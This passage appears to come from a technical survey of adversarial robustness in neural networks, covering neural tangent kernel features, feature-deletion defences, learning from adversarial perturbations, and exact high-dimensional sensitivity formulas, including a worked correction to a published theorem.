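At the training inputs, the eigenvalue cancels because $\Theta(X,X)\,v_i=\lambda_i v_i$. The feature's value at $x_j$ is therefore $(v_i\cdot y)$ times the $j$-th entry of $v_i$, which is the part of the label that this eigenvector accounts for. The cancellation is generally incomplete elsewhere, so a feature with a small eigenvalue can have modest values at the training inputs but change quickly near them.

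The gradient splits in the same way, $\nabla f_\infty=\sum_i\nabla f^{(i)}$. Tsilivis and Kempe write the gradient of the cross-entropy as a weighted sum of the gradients that each feature would have on its own, with weights that are always positive. One can therefore show an attack direction as a set of images, one for each feature. The split holds only before FGSM takes signs. At each pixel, the features with the steepest slopes largely determine the sign, and the flatter ones may have no influence on the attack.

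### Two inputs 10 degrees apart

The two unit-length training inputs from earlier are 10 degrees apart, and their Gram matrix under the two-layer ReLU kernel has eigenvectors (1, 1) and (1, −1). The label vector is parallel to the first eigenvector if both labels are +1, and to the second if they are +1 and −1. In either case the predictor consists of a single kernel feature, so one can compare the two features directly.

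| | Equal labels | Opposite labels |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenvalue | 0.965 | 0.035 |
| Inverse eigenvalue | 1.04 | 28.6 |
| Steepest slope along the unit circle, per radian | 0.8 | 11.5 |
| Euclidean distance from a training input to the decision boundary | 1.00 | 0.087 |

Both features have size 1 at both training inputs. An attacker has to move an input by almost its entire length to change the predicted class when the two labels are equal, but 9 percent of its length is enough when they are opposite.

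The kernel has its own measure of roughness, which explains why the eigenvalue matters. For a predictor $f(x)=\sum_j c_j\Theta(x,x_j)$, define $\|f\|^2=\sum_{j,k}c_jc_k\Theta(x_j,x_k)$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then limits how much $f$ can change between any two inputs:

$$|f(x)-f(x')|\le\|f\|\,\sqrt{\Theta(x,x)+\Theta(x',x')-2\,\Theta(x,x')}.$$

For a kernel feature, $\|f^{(i)}\|^2=(v_i\cdot y)^2/\lambda_i$. In the example, the square root in the bound is 0.264 for the two training inputs. With equal labels, the predictor's norm is 1.44, so it can change by at most 0.38 between them. With opposite labels, the norm is 7.56, so the predictor can change by up to 2.0, exactly the change the labels require.

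A feature of given size on the data is thus guaranteed to be fairly flat if its eigenvalue is large, whereas one with a small eigenvalue can be steep but need not be. Rescaling a classifier's output changes none of its decisions, so fragility depends on a feature's slope relative to its value, and the factor $1/\lambda_i$ cannot make a feature fragile by itself.

The labels also contribute to the vulnerability in this example. Any classifier that labels both inputs correctly must change its prediction somewhere within the same 10 degrees, so no training method could give both inputs a wider margin than this one does. Small eigenvalues correspond to differences between inputs that are nearly identical under the kernel. When the labels depend on such differences, fitting them exactly produces a steep predictor.

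### Where the robust features lie

Tsilivis and Kempe computed kernel features for infinite-width networks, using fully connected networks of five depths and convolutional networks of two. The tasks were again classifying the ten MNIST digits and distinguishing cars from airplanes in CIFAR-10. They measured each feature's usefulness as its accuracy on held-out images, and its robustness as its accuracy after an FGSM attack computed from that feature alone. They then plotted the first 100 features by usefulness and robustness, with each Gram matrix built from 10,000 images.

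Features with the largest eigenvalues tended to be robust on both datasets and for all the architectures. Many others were useful but non-robust. They predicted the label well above chance, but the attack removed nearly all of their accuracy. The feature gradients, when plotted, were consistent with this division. On a car image, the fourth feature seemed to follow the dominant colour and the fifth to pick out horizontal edges, while the gradients of the useful, non-robust features looked like noise.

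This is more direct evidence than the relabelling experiment provides, because it identifies specific functions in the predictor that predict the label but stop doing so under a small perturbation. It also suggests why a network might lose robustness as training continues, since gradient descent fits components with large eigenvalues first. Tsilivis and Kempe observed that loss gradients change from coherent patterns into noise during training, as this explanation predicts.

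The order of the eigenvalues is only a rough guide to robustness, though. Tsilivis and Kempe show useful, non-robust features from earlier as well as later in the spectrum. A linear kernel shows one reason for exceptions. Each of its features is proportional to $u\cdot x$ for some unit vector $u$, and the feature's eigenvalue is proportional to the average squared size of $u\cdot x$. A maximum-norm attack of size $\epsilon$ can change $u\cdot x$ by up to $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute entries of $u$. That sum is about 55 if $u$ spreads evenly over all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, and 10 if it spreads evenly over only 100 of them. Because the eigenvalue scales with the square of $u\cdot x$, the feature that uses the whole image needs an eigenvalue roughly 31 times as large to be equally robust.

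Tsilivis and Kempe also define "robust" leniently, counting any feature whose accuracy an attacker cannot drive to zero. A feature that puts every image in the same class keeps 50 percent accuracy on a balanced two-class task under any attack, even though it carries no information about the class. The top eigenvector can come close to this, since its component on MNIST is nearly constant. The interesting features are robust and also beat chance on clean images.

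On MNIST, the formula severely limits how useful a single feature can be. With ten classes, a kernel feature is one number that depends on the image, multiplied by a fixed list of ten class scores. The feature predicts the class with the highest score if the number is positive and the class with the lowest score if it is negative. A single feature can therefore predict only two of the ten digits, so its accuracy cannot much exceed 20 percent, though it counts as useful above 10 percent. We learn more about individual features from the two-class CIFAR-10 results.

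Since FGSM takes only one step, the measured robustness of each feature is an upper bound. This may not matter much. When Tsilivis and Kempe attacked kernel predictors with examples made from the full predictor, FGSM and ten steps of PGD gave overlapping accuracy curves. They did not report this comparison for features attacked one at a time.

Individual features also need not be stable. If two eigenvalues are nearly equal, adding a few training images can rotate the two eigenvectors into mixtures of each other, and the corresponding features change even though their sum barely does. This is more likely deep in the spectrum, where eigenvalues are closer together. Tsilivis and Kempe found that features near the top are fairly consistent across architectures. Some of this agreement arises because five of the seven kernels are for fully connected networks and compare images using the same information.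 As Cagnetta and colleagues explain, gradient descent on such a network with Gaussian initial weights depends on the data only through inner products. The agreement with the two convolutional kernels is better evidence that the features reflect the data.

### Keeping only the robust features

If a separable set of non-robust features caused adversarial vulnerability, removing them should leave a robust classifier. To test this, Tsilivis and Kempe ranked all kernel features by their accuracy under attack and built predictors from the $r$ most robust features for different values of $r$, keeping each feature's original eigenvalue. They attacked each truncated predictor with FGSM and ten-step PGD perturbations, both those computed for that predictor and those computed for the full one.

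Deleting features helped somewhat when classifying cars versus airplanes, where robust accuracy was highest at an intermediate number of features and fell when more were added. It did not work when classifying the ten digits, where no truncated predictor was both robust and non-trivially accurate. Tsilivis and Kempe conclude that the robust features of a normally trained model are unlikely to suffice for robust classification, and that something like adversarial training is needed.

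Two effects probably contribute to the failure on MNIST. Each feature can predict only two digits, so the predictor needs many features to separate all ten and must include less robust ones from further down the ranking. A predictor that sums robust features can also be non-robust itself. Suppose that on some image with label +1, one feature outputs 1.0 and an attack can lower it by at most 0.6, so it remains correct. A second feature is wrong on this image and outputs −0.7. Their sum is 0.3, which is correct, but even if the attack changes only the first feature, it can lower the sum to −0.3. Ranking features individually cannot detect this weakness, because it comes from the small sum.

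The test therefore rules out making the predictor robust by selecting among the kernel's features at their original weights. The kernel may still have a robust predictor, since Tsilivis and Kempe did not try other weights or mixtures of eigenvectors. Outside the kernel regime, adversarial training also changes the kernel itself, including the top of its spectrum, which selecting among fixed features cannot do.

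### Robust Feature Inference

Singh and colleagues used feature deletion to defend networks that are already trained. They treat a network as a map $\phi$ from the image to the last hidden layer, followed by output weights $\beta_c$ for each class $c$. They compute $\Sigma$, the average of $\phi(x)\phi(x)^\top$ over the training images, and find its eigenvectors $u_i$ and eigenvalues $\lambda_i$. They score each eigenvector for each class by $\lambda_i(\beta_c\cdot u_i)^2$, keep the $K$ highest-scoring eigenvectors for every class, usually with $K$ equal to the number of classes, and project the output weights onto them. The last layer is changed only once, so the network takes no longer to classify an image.

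These directions are closely related to kernel features because they correspond to eigenvectors of the kernel obtained by training only the output layer, with the hidden layers fixed at their final learned values. The method applies the idea of kernel features to networks that have learned features, although it uses a different kernel from the NTK.

The justification is a lower bound. Let $M$ be a linear map applied to the hidden representation, let $\Delta$ be the Euclidean attack budget, and let $s_c$ be the expected agreement between label and output for class $c$ after the worst perturbation. Singh and colleagues prove that

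$$s_c\ \ge\ \beta_c^\top\Sigma M\beta_c-L\Delta\,\|M\|\,\|\beta_c\|\sqrt{\sigma^2+\beta_c^\top\Sigma\beta_c}.$$

The proof assumes that $\phi$ never changes by more than $L$ times the change in the input, and that the labels equal the network's output plus independent noise with variance at most $\sigma^2$. Among projections onto eigenvectors of $\Sigma$, the highest-scoring ones maximize this bound.

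But the bound does not measure how robust a direction is. The attack enters only through the second term, which is the same for every projection because every projection has norm 1. Maximizing the bound therefore means maximizing the first term, which measures how well the retained part predicts clean labels. Singh and colleagues prove this equivalence and present it as an advantage, since the most robust directions are then also the most informative. The two inputs 10 degrees apart show the problem. With opposite labels and least-squares output weights, the steep feature scores 1 and the flat feature scores 0, so the method would keep the steep one.

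They also offer a proof that kernel features with large eigenvalues are more robust, a pattern Tsilivis and Kempe had only observed. The argument expands $f^{(i)}$ around an input and shows that a bounded perturbation changes it by at most a constant times $1/\lambda_i$. The proof assumes that the kernel's gradient varies smoothly, which is false for the two-layer ReLU kernel because that kernel has kinks at the training inputs. This is easy to repair, since the conclusion only needs a bounded slope. A more important limitation is that the result only gives an upper bound on the absolute change. It does not show that features with small eigenvalues are fragile, or how large the change is relative to the feature.

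The numerical check uses a linear model with 100 inputs and 1,000 Gaussian training points. The true variance is 1 in every direction except one, where it is about 1.3, but in a sample of this size the measured variances range from roughly 0.5 to 1.7 by chance alone. Features with larger eigenvalues changed less under perturbation, as the bound suggests and as one would expect for a linear model, where the slope of a feature is proportional to $|v_i\cdot y|/\sqrt{\lambda_i}$. Yet on new data almost all of these features have about the same typical distance to their decision boundary, because the true variances are equal, so they are about equally robust as classifiers.

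Singh and colleagues' experiments are more informative than the theory. The table gives the percent accuracy of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 before and after the projection. The attacks were adaptive, meaning PGD had access to the projected network. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training.

| Training | Clean images | PGD, maximum norm 8/255, 40 steps | PGD, Euclidean 0.5, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
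| Ordinary | 95.28 → 88.53 | 1.02 → 4.35 | 0.39 → 9.73 |
| Adversarial, with PGD | 83.53 → 83.22 | 42.20 → 43.29 | 54.61 → 55.03 |
| TRADES | 81.22 → 80.68 | 51.93 → 53.50 | 59.87 → 61.27 |

After projection, a normally trained network loses almost 7 points of clean accuracy and still has almost no adversarial robustness, while adversarially trained networks gain about a point of robust accuracy and lose little clean accuracy. Projecting the adversarially trained network's second-to-last layer instead lowers its robust accuracy from 42.20 to 36.06 percent, so keeping the top of the spectrum does not help at every layer.

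Gains of one or two points are meaningful only if the attack comes close to the worst perturbation, and two results suggest that this one did not. Attacking the original PGD-trained network directly reduced its accuracy to 42.20 percent, but adversarial examples made for the projected version reduced it to 34.80 percent. Temperature scaling, which divides all of a network's outputs by the same constant and so cannot change the predicted class of any input, raised the projected network's measured robust accuracy from 43.29 to 50.08 percent. Most of that increase presumably reflects a less effective attack.

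Singh and colleagues also used AutoAttack, a stronger suite that combines several attacks. For a large network trained with extra data, they report that the projection raised accuracy under attack from 59.53 to 60.72 percent on CIFAR-10. But FAB, one of the attacks in the suite, reduced the projected network's accuracy to 60.21 percent by itself, and the full suite should lower accuracy at least as much as any single attack in it. The real gain is therefore probably no more than 0.7 points. On CIFAR-100, another network rose from 31.08 to 31.29 percent, or to 31.91 percent with the best value of $K$. These results are consistent with the discarded directions contributing some vulnerability, but most of the vulnerability remains after the projection.

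### Learning from perturbations alone

The relabelling experiment has since acquired a theory of its own, and the basic mechanism is simple. Suppose a classifier has a linear decision boundary with unit normal vector $w$. An attack that pushes image $x_n$ towards the target label $t_n=\pm1$ adds $\epsilon t_n w$. If one now trains on the perturbed images with the target labels, the simplest classifier one can form is their label-weighted sum:

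$$\sum_n t_n\,(x_n+\epsilon t_n w)=\sum_n t_n x_n+n\epsilon w.$$

If the targets are random, the images mostly cancel, while every perturbation contributes the same vector $w$. For 50,000 images of unit length, the image term has a typical length of about 224 and the perturbation term has a length of $50{,}000\,\epsilon$. The perturbation term is typically larger once $\epsilon$ exceeds about half a percent of an image's length.

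The earlier of the two papers by Kumano and colleagues proves a version of this for networks with one hidden layer trained for unlimited time. The attack direction is a weighted sum of all the training images, each multiplied by its label, so noise-like perturbations contain class information. The new classifier agrees with the old one except on inputs that closely resemble a few training images. The proof also holds when the perturbations are added to pure noise, which rules out leakage from image backgrounds.

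Its conditions rule out ordinary image datasets. The training images must be so close to perpendicular to one another that their number cannot exceed the input dimension, whereas CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images in 3,072 dimensions. The perturbation budget must also shrink as the dataset grows. Random targets are also a simplification, because in a two-class problem about half of them are correct. In the original experiment every target is wrong, so the image term no longer cancels out and instead counteracts the perturbations.

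The later paper by Kumano and colleagues removes the restriction on the data by moving to the kernel regime. It studies a wide two-layer network whose first-layer weights and biases are trained, and the attack is a single gradient step. When every training image has equal weight, the perturbation of $x_n$ is parallel to $\sum_k y_k\,\Phi(x_n,x_k)\,x_k$, apart from a bounded remainder. For ReLU, $\Phi$ is the same kind of activation probability that appears in the two-layer kernel.

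A second network trained only on such perturbations then makes the same prediction as the first at any input where the leading part of each network's output is large enough and the two leading parts agree in sign. The sign condition is close to the conclusion itself, so the theorem mainly reduces a question about two trained networks to one about two explicit formulas. Longer training, more data and higher dimension make the size conditions easier to meet, provided the Euclidean budget grows like $\sqrt d$, as it does when the maximum-norm budget is fixed.

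The required width grows at least as fast as $d^2$, which is about 9.4 million for CIFAR-10 before including other factors. As with other NTK proofs, much narrower networks suffice in experiments. Kumano and colleagues found that about 100 neurons were enough to confirm the theorems on high-dimensional Gaussian data.

These theorems show that perturbations carry class information, but it need not be fragile. The earlier paper leaves open whether the patterns in the perturbations are robust. The simplest case in the later paper uses a loss that never levels off, so every training image keeps the same weight and the inverse Gram matrix never appears. The resulting predictor is proportional to $\sum_i\lambda_i f^{(i)}(x)$. Compared with the interpolating predictor $\sum_i f^{(i)}(x)$, it suppresses the features with small eigenvalues. For the two inputs 10 degrees apart, it would multiply the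 flat feature by 0.965 and the steep one by 0.035. The perturbations in this case therefore mostly carry features with large eigenvalues, which Tsilivis and Kempe found to be more robust.

Non-robust solutions also arise outside the kernel regime. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) proves that ordinary training converges to a non-robust solution when a two-layer network learns features from data with an assumed structure.

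## Exact formulas for sensitivity in high dimension

Experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 cannot easily separate the possible causes of a steep predictor: too few training images, noisy labels, random initialization, the architecture, or the target function itself. Theorists can separate them by choosing a learning problem simple enough to have exact formulas for both test error and gradient energy. Dohmatob and Bietti did this in *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes*, using a problem for which Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues had already computed the test error in *Limitations of Lazy Training of Two-layers Neural Networks* (2019).

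### A quadratic target and unlimited data

Each input $x$ has $d$ independent Gaussian coordinates with mean 0 and variance 1. The target is

$$f_*(x)=x^\top Bx-\mathrm{tr}(B),$$

where $B$ is a symmetric matrix without negative eigenvalues. Subtracting the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) gives the target an average of zero. The learner has unlimited examples, so it cannot overfit, and label noise would average out. Any sensitivity that remains must come from the target, the architecture or the training method.

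The network has one hidden layer of $m$ neurons, and both $m$ and $d$ go to infinity with the ratio $\rho=m/d$ fixed. Random quantities become more predictable as the dimension grows. At $d=450$, the size used in the simulations, the squared length of an input typically differs from 450 by only about 7 percent. The eigenvalues of large random weight matrices also become predictable, so the sensitivity of a network with random weights converges to a value that one can calculate.

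The NTK limit sends the width to infinity while the dimension stays fixed. In the high-dimensional limit, the width can be smaller than the dimension, and the interesting cases have $\rho<1$. The narrower MNIST network that Tsilivis and Kempe attacked had 1,000 neurons for 784 pixels, a ratio of about 1.3.

The squared norm $\|M\|^2$ of a matrix $M$ is the sum of its squared entries. The centred quadratic $x^\top Mx-\mathrm{tr}(M)$ becomes $\sum_i\mu_i(x_i^2-1)$ in coordinates along the eigenvectors of $M$, where the $\mu_i$ are the eigenvalues. Each $x_i^2-1$ has variance 2, so the quadratic has variance $2\|M\|^2$. Its gradient is $2Mx$, so its gradient energy is $4\|M\|^2$.

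Dohmatob and Bietti divide a model's mean squared error by the target's variance, $2\|B\|^2$, to get a normalized error. They divide the model's gradient energy by the target's gradient energy, $4\|B\|^2$, to get a normalized sensitivity. A perfect model has error 0 and sensitivity 1, while a model that always outputs zero has error 1 and sensitivity 0.

### Four trained models

All the models below use the quadratic activation $\sigma(z)=z^2$, up to a constant.

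In the fully trained network, $\sum_j(w_j\cdot x)^2+s$, training adjusts both the weights $w_j$ and the offset $s$. Ghorbani and colleagues prove that stochastic gradient descent, taking small steps with a new example each time, finds the best network of this form. That network keeps the $m$ largest eigenvalues of $B$ with their eigenvectors and drops the rest. If the eigenvalues are $b_1\ge b_2\ge\dots\ge b_d$, the normalized error is the share of $\sum_k b_k^2$ from the dropped eigenvalues, and the normalized sensitivity is the share from the kept ones. The network learns features, since its weights turn towards the directions that matter most to the target.

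In the random features model, the frozen $w_j$ are independent Gaussian vectors with covariance matrix $\Gamma$ and a squared length of about 1.

The neural tangent model is the linearized network

$$f(x)=2\sum_{j=1}^m(w_j\cdot x)(a_j\cdot x)-c,$$

where the $w_j$ are again random and fixed, and training chooses the offset $c$ and the vectors $a_j$, which represent the changes in the first-layer weights. For isotropic weights ($\Gamma=I/d$) and $\rho<1$, Ghorbani and colleagues found that its average normalized error is

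$$(1-\rho)^2(1-\beta)+(1-\rho)\beta,\qquad \beta=\frac{\mathrm{tr}(B)^2}{d\,\|B\|^2}.$$

The number $\beta$ is 1 when $B$ is a multiple of the identity and close to 0 when $B$ has only a few nonzero eigenvalues. If $\rho\ge1$, the error is zero.

The remaining model adds the network's initial output to the neural tangent model, as in the actual first-order expansion of a network.

These formulas describe the best fit each model can achieve. They do not guarantee that a real network of width $m$ would stay close to its linearization while training on unlimited data.

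### Alignment between random weights and the target

How much a random features model learns depends on how well $\Gamma$ matches $B$. Dohmatob and Bietti define the task alignment as

$$\alpha=\frac{\mathrm{tr}(B\Gamma)}{\|B\|\,\|\Gamma\|},$$

which is the cosine of the angle between the two matrices if one treats each as a long vector of entries. As the number of neurons per input dimension grows, the normalized error tends to $1-\alpha^2$ and the normalized sensitivity to $\alpha^2$.

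The model has only $m$ trainable parameters, while $B$ has $d(d+1)/2$ free entries. In high dimension, every random neuron has nearly the same correlation with the target, so the best output weights are nearly equal. The learned matrix is then a multiple of $\sum_j w_jw_j^\top$, a noisy copy of $\Gamma$, and training determines only its scale.

For isotropic weights, $\alpha^2=\beta$ and the normalized sensitivity at finite width is $\beta\rho/(1+\rho)$, where the factor $\rho/(1+\rho)$ accounts for the noise in the copy. In one simulation, Ghorbani and colleagues drew the eigenvalues of $B$ from an exponential distribution, for which $\beta$ is about 1/2. Isotropic random features then leave at least half of the target's variance unexplained, however large $\rho$ is. With $\Gamma$ proportional to $B$, the error goes to zero, but choosing such weights requires knowing the target.

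### The neural tangent model at half width

Let $B$ be the identity, $d=450$ and $m=225$. The target is $\|x\|^2-450$. The random weights $w_j$ span a 225-dimensional subspace, and $P$ denotes the orthogonal projection onto it. The best neural tangent predictor is $\|Px\|^2-225$, because every term in the model contains a factor $w_j\cdot x$, which is zero for an input perpendicular to all the weights.

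The target has variance $2\times450=900$, and the part the model misses has variance $2\times225=450$, so the normalized error is 0.5. The target's gradient is $2x$, with energy $4\times450=1{,}800$, while the predictor's gradient is $2Px$, with energy 900. The normalized sensitivity is therefore also 0.5.

Dohmatob and Bietti found that error and sensitivity sum to one in the fully trained network, in the random features model as $\rho$ grows, and in the neural tangent model when $B$ is a multiple of the identity. They describe this as a trade-off between approximation and robustness.

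### Why the two numbers sum to one

Suppose that a model can multiply its output by any positive constant, and that training has found the best fit $f$. Then no rescaling of $f$ can reduce the error, which requires $\mathbb{E}[(f_*-f)f]=0$. The fit and the remaining error are thus orthogonal, and Pythagoras' theorem gives

$$\mathbb{E}f_*^2=\mathbb{E}f^2+\mathbb{E}(f_*-f)^2.$$

Dividing by $\mathbb{E}f_*^2$ shows that the normalized error and the share of variance that the model explains sum to one. For centred quadratics, gradient energy is twice the variance, so normalized sensitivity equals the share of variance explained, which is the model's $R^2$.

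For the neural tangent model, the learned matrix is the orthogonal projection of $B$ onto the matrices the model can represent. The fully trained network's matrices do not form a linear space, but one can still rescale them, so the argument also applies there. The argument does not depend on a particular choice of $B$ or $\rho$.

It does require quadratics. Under Gaussian inputs, a polynomial component of degree $k$ (in the orthogonal expansion into Hermite polynomials) has gradient energy equal to $k$ times its variance. Random features with a ReLU activation, shifted to have mean zero, also produce linear and higher-degree components. For isotropic weights, $B$ proportional to the identity and $\rho=0.5$, Dohmatob and Bietti's general formula gives an error of about 0.867 and a sensitivity of about 0.120, which sum to 0.987. With a quadratic activation, the same formula gives 2/3 and 1/3.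 (Their separate corollary for this activation would give a sensitivity of 0.04, because its derivation drops a term.)

### An error in the published formula

For the neural tangent model with $\rho\le1$, Dohmatob and Bietti's Theorem 6.1 gives the normalized sensitivity as

$$\frac{\rho+\rho^2}{2}+\frac{(\rho-\rho^2)\beta}{2}.$$

When $\beta=1$, the formula gives $\rho$ and the sum is one. When $\beta$ is close to 0 and $\rho=0.5$, the normalized error is 0.25, so the projection argument requires 0.75, but the formula gives 0.375.

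A case with two inputs and one neuron shows where the difference arises. Let the target be $\frac12(x_1+x_2)^2-1$ and the neuron's weight vector be $(1,0)$. The neural tangent model can then produce $x_1$ times any linear function of the inputs, plus a constant, so it can match the target's $x_1^2$ and $x_1x_2$ terms but not its $x_2^2$ term.

| | Least-squares fit | Fit used in the sensitivity proof |
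|---|---|---|
| Predictor, up to a constant | $\frac12x_1^2+x_1x_2$ | $\frac12x_1^2+\frac12x_1x_2$ |
| Normalized error | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Normalized sensitivity | 0.75 | 0.375 |

The proof of Theorem 6.1 halves the cross term by taking the learned matrix to be $(PB+BP)/2$, whereas least squares in general gives $PB+BP-PBP$. The two matrices differ only in the entries that link the span of the weights to the directions perpendicular to it. These entries are zero when $B$ is a multiple of the identity. The simulations of this model use only such targets, so they could not reveal the problem. The numbers in the table match those for $\beta$ near 0 and $\rho=0.5$ because in both cases half of the squared length of the target's main eigenvector lies in the span of the weights.

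The corrected sensitivity for $\rho\le1$ is

$$1-(1-\rho)^2(1-\beta)-(1-\rho)\beta.$$

This correction comes from a direct calculation, not a published erratum. Dohmatob and Bietti last revised their paper in July 2022. Two published results support the correction. Dohmatob and Bietti's own proof for the test error of the model with an initial output uses the correct least-squares minimum. Ghorbani and colleagues derive the same expression in a classification problem, where it is the share of the difference between two Gaussian classes that the neural tangent model captures.

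The correction changes how the models compare. At $\rho=0.5$, with isotropic weights and quadratic activations, the normalized values are as follows.

| Model | Error, $B$ proportional to identity | Sensitivity | Error, low-rank $B$ | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random features | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1 | 0 |
| Neural tangent | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 (published: 0.375) |
| Fully trained | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |

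The published value makes the neural tangent model look unusually good on a low-rank target, because the model appears to explain three quarters of the variance with little more than a third of the target's gradient energy. This advantage disappears when the value is corrected.

### A zero predictor counts as perfectly robust

On a low-rank target, the fully trained network has the highest sensitivity because it has learned the target exactly, while the random features model has zero sensitivity because it has learned nothing. Dohmatob and Bietti also show that increasing the penalty on the random features model's output weights without bound drives its sensitivity to zero, because it drives the model's output to zero.

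Every centred quadratic is equally steep relative to its own variance. By the sum rule, two best-fit quadratic models with the same test error must have the same sensitivity, so sensitivity cannot show that one training regime is more robust than another at equal accuracy.

Dohmatob and Bietti justify gradient energy as an approximation to adversarial error, but they say that this approximation requires a nearly perfect model. For a poor model, the error that exists before any attack matters too. Consider a target with $B$ proportional to the identity, a best-fit model with normalized error $e$, and an attacker with a Euclidean budget $r$. To first order, the attacker increases the existing error by $r\|\nabla f(x)\|$. In high dimension, the existing error is approximately Gaussian and the gradient has nearly constant length, so the adversarial risk, as a fraction of the target's variance,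 is about

$$e+2r^2(1-e)+\frac{4}{\sqrt\pi}\,r\sqrt{e(1-e)}.$$

At $d=450$, a budget of 0.1 is about half a percent of an input's typical length. With this budget, the adversarial risk is 0.02 for the perfect model, 0.62 for the model with error 0.5, and 1 for the zero predictor. The perfect model therefore has the lowest risk despite having the highest sensitivity. It becomes worse than the zero predictor only when the budget exceeds about 0.71, or 3 percent of the input's typical length. At that budget, the model with error 0.5 is worse than both, with a risk of about 1.8.

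Even the perfect model's adversarial risk depends partly on how risk is defined. The standard definition compares the prediction at the perturbed input with the original label, although the target has changed with the input. Comparing the prediction with the target at the perturbed input would give the perfect model zero error.

In these formulas, a model trained to its best fit on unlimited data never has more gradient energy than the target. For $\rho\ge1$, the neural tangent model and the fully trained network both equal the target. Lazy training alone therefore does not make quadratic networks steeper than the target. Any excess gradient energy must come from limited data, label noise, incomplete training or what remains of the random initialization.

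### Sensitivity inherited from initialization

To study the effect of random initialization, Dohmatob and Bietti keep the initial output $f_0(x)=\sum_jz_j(w_j\cdot x)^2$, where the output weights $z_j$ are independent Gaussians with variance $1/m$. The initial network's gradient energy is about 4, so its normalized sensitivity is about $1/\|B\|^2$. In their simulations with $d=450$, the initial network has about the same gradient energy as the target when $B=I/\sqrt d$, which they call small initialization, and about 450 times as much when $B=I/d$, which they call large initialization. Full training then reduces gradient energy if the initial network is steeper than the target and raises it if the initial network is flatter.

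Their Theorem 6.2 states that keeping $f_0$ in the neural tangent model leaves the average test error unchanged but adds the initial network's full sensitivity. This cannot hold for training to completion on unlimited data. Setting $a_j=z_jw_j/2$ in the neural tangent model produces exactly $f_0$, so training can cancel the initial output. Least squares does cancel it, so the final predictor is the same with or without $f_0$. When $\rho\ge1$, the error is zero, so the predictor equals the target and its normalized sensitivity must be 1. The theorem instead gives about 2 for the small initialization and about 451 for the large one.

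The proof measures the gradient energy of the change that training makes, including the part that cancels $f_0$, and does not add $f_0$ back before taking the gradient. Dohmatob and Bietti report that their simulations match the formula, so the simulations presumably measured the same change. For random features, they note that initialization has no effect on the final model when there is no penalty.

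The initial output survives if training stops early. As a stand-in for early stopping, Dohmatob and Bietti put a penalty $\lambda$ on the squared change in the output weights of the random features model. With a quadratic activation, a fraction $\lambda/(\lambda+2)$ of the initial output remains. On average over random starts, it adds

$$\frac{1}{\|B\|^2}\left(\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+2}\right)^2$$

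to the normalized sensitivity and the same amount to the normalized error. With $\lambda=2$ and $\|B\|=1$, both rise by 0.25. The increases are equal because $f_0$ is itself a centred quadratic.

Limited data also leaves part of the initial output in place. In the kernel regression formula, this leftover term is the initial output minus the kernel's fit to that output at the training inputs. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2019) prove in *A type of generalization error induced by initialization in deep neural networks* that the term raises the average test error by exactly its mean squared size.

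But its effect on sensitivity can be much larger. The leftover is the part that the kernel could not reconstruct from the training inputs, which is usually the rapidly varying part. Suppose the target is quadratic and the leftover is a polynomial component of degree 20 with 1 percent of the target's variance. The leftover adds 0.01 to the normalized error but 0.1 to the normalized sensitivity, because gradient energy is proportional to degree. An initial output can therefore make a network noticeably steeper with little effect on its average error.

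The leftover from the random start also slows learning. *On the Impacts of the Random Initialization in the Neural Tangent Kernel Theory* (Chen, 2024) shows that with an ordinary random start, a wide network's test error falls no faster than $n^{-3/(d+3)}$, where $n$ is the number of examples and $d$ is the number of input values. For CIFAR-10, where $d = 3{,}072$, a thousand times more data would lower this limit by less than 1 percent.

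One remedy is to start with smaller output weights. Multiplying them by $c$ multiplies both the gradient energy of $f_0$ and the first-layer kernel by $c^2$. But the smaller kernel slows training and, by the criterion of Chizat and colleagues, moves the network away from the lazy regime unless greater width compensates.

Cancelling the initial output avoids this side effect. Zhang and colleagues pair whole networks with opposite signs, much as Chizat and colleagues pair neurons, and scale each copy by $1/\sqrt2$ to leave the initial kernel unchanged. They found that the method sped up training and improved test error, including in networks outside the kernel regime. To obtain the clean kernel predictor by subtraction, one has to subtract $f_0$ from the model before training and keep the initial network for test time. Tsilivis and Kempe subtracted $f_0$ after training, which gives a different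 result. If the trained network fits the labels with $f_0$ included, subtracting it afterwards also removes $f_0$ from the predictions at the training inputs.

### Finite data and other targets

Later exact analyses cover other problems. *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) concerns linear classifiers, and *Homogenization of $\ell_2$-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (2026) describes adversarial training under stochastic gradient descent.

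*Precise asymptotic analysis of Sobolev training for random feature models* (Fisher, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the closest extension to finite data. The number of examples now grows in proportion to the dimension and the width, and the target is a nonlinear function of a single direction in the input. Sobolev training fits the target's gradients as well as its values. Fisher and colleagues give the learner the gradient along only a few directions, and they compute the errors in both values and gradients for this method and for ordinary training on values alone.

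Their gradient error is the squared difference between the model's gradient and the target's along those few directions. A zero predictor scores poorly because its gradient is wrong wherever the target's is nonzero. Using this measure on the full gradient in Dohmatob and Bietti's problem would remove the trade-off, because the difference between two centred quadratics is another centred quadratic, which makes the normalized gradient error equal to the normalized test error.

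With finite data, both errors show double descent. They rise as the model becomes just large enough to fit all its training data, then fall as it grows further. Gradient data helps mainly when the model has too few parameters to fit all the data. In one example with ReLU features and no noise, gradient data improved the gradients of heavily overparameterized models only slightly and made their predicted values worse. Training on correct gradients therefore doesn't guarantee accurate gradients at other inputs, at least for fixed random features.

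Parts of the derivation rely on the replica method from statistical physics, which is not fully proven here, but Fisher and colleagues checked the results against simulations in 100 dimensions. They leave networks that learn features to future work.

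## Bounds on the sensitivity of lazily trained networks

The exact formulas of Dohmatob and Bietti require Gaussian inputs, a quadratic target and unlimited data. A bound can hold much more generally, for many data distributions at once, for finite and noisy datasets, or for every network whose weights lie in a certain region. Bounds usually contain an unknown constant, however, so they show how sensitivity grows with the size of the problem but rarely how large it is for a particular network.

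### The law of robustness

The founding conjecture, from Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj's *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks* (2020), is that on generic data, a two-layer network with $m$ neurons that fits $n$ noisy labels must have a Lipschitz constant (its steepest slope) of order at least $\sqrt{n/m}$. A smooth fit would then need about one neuron per training example.

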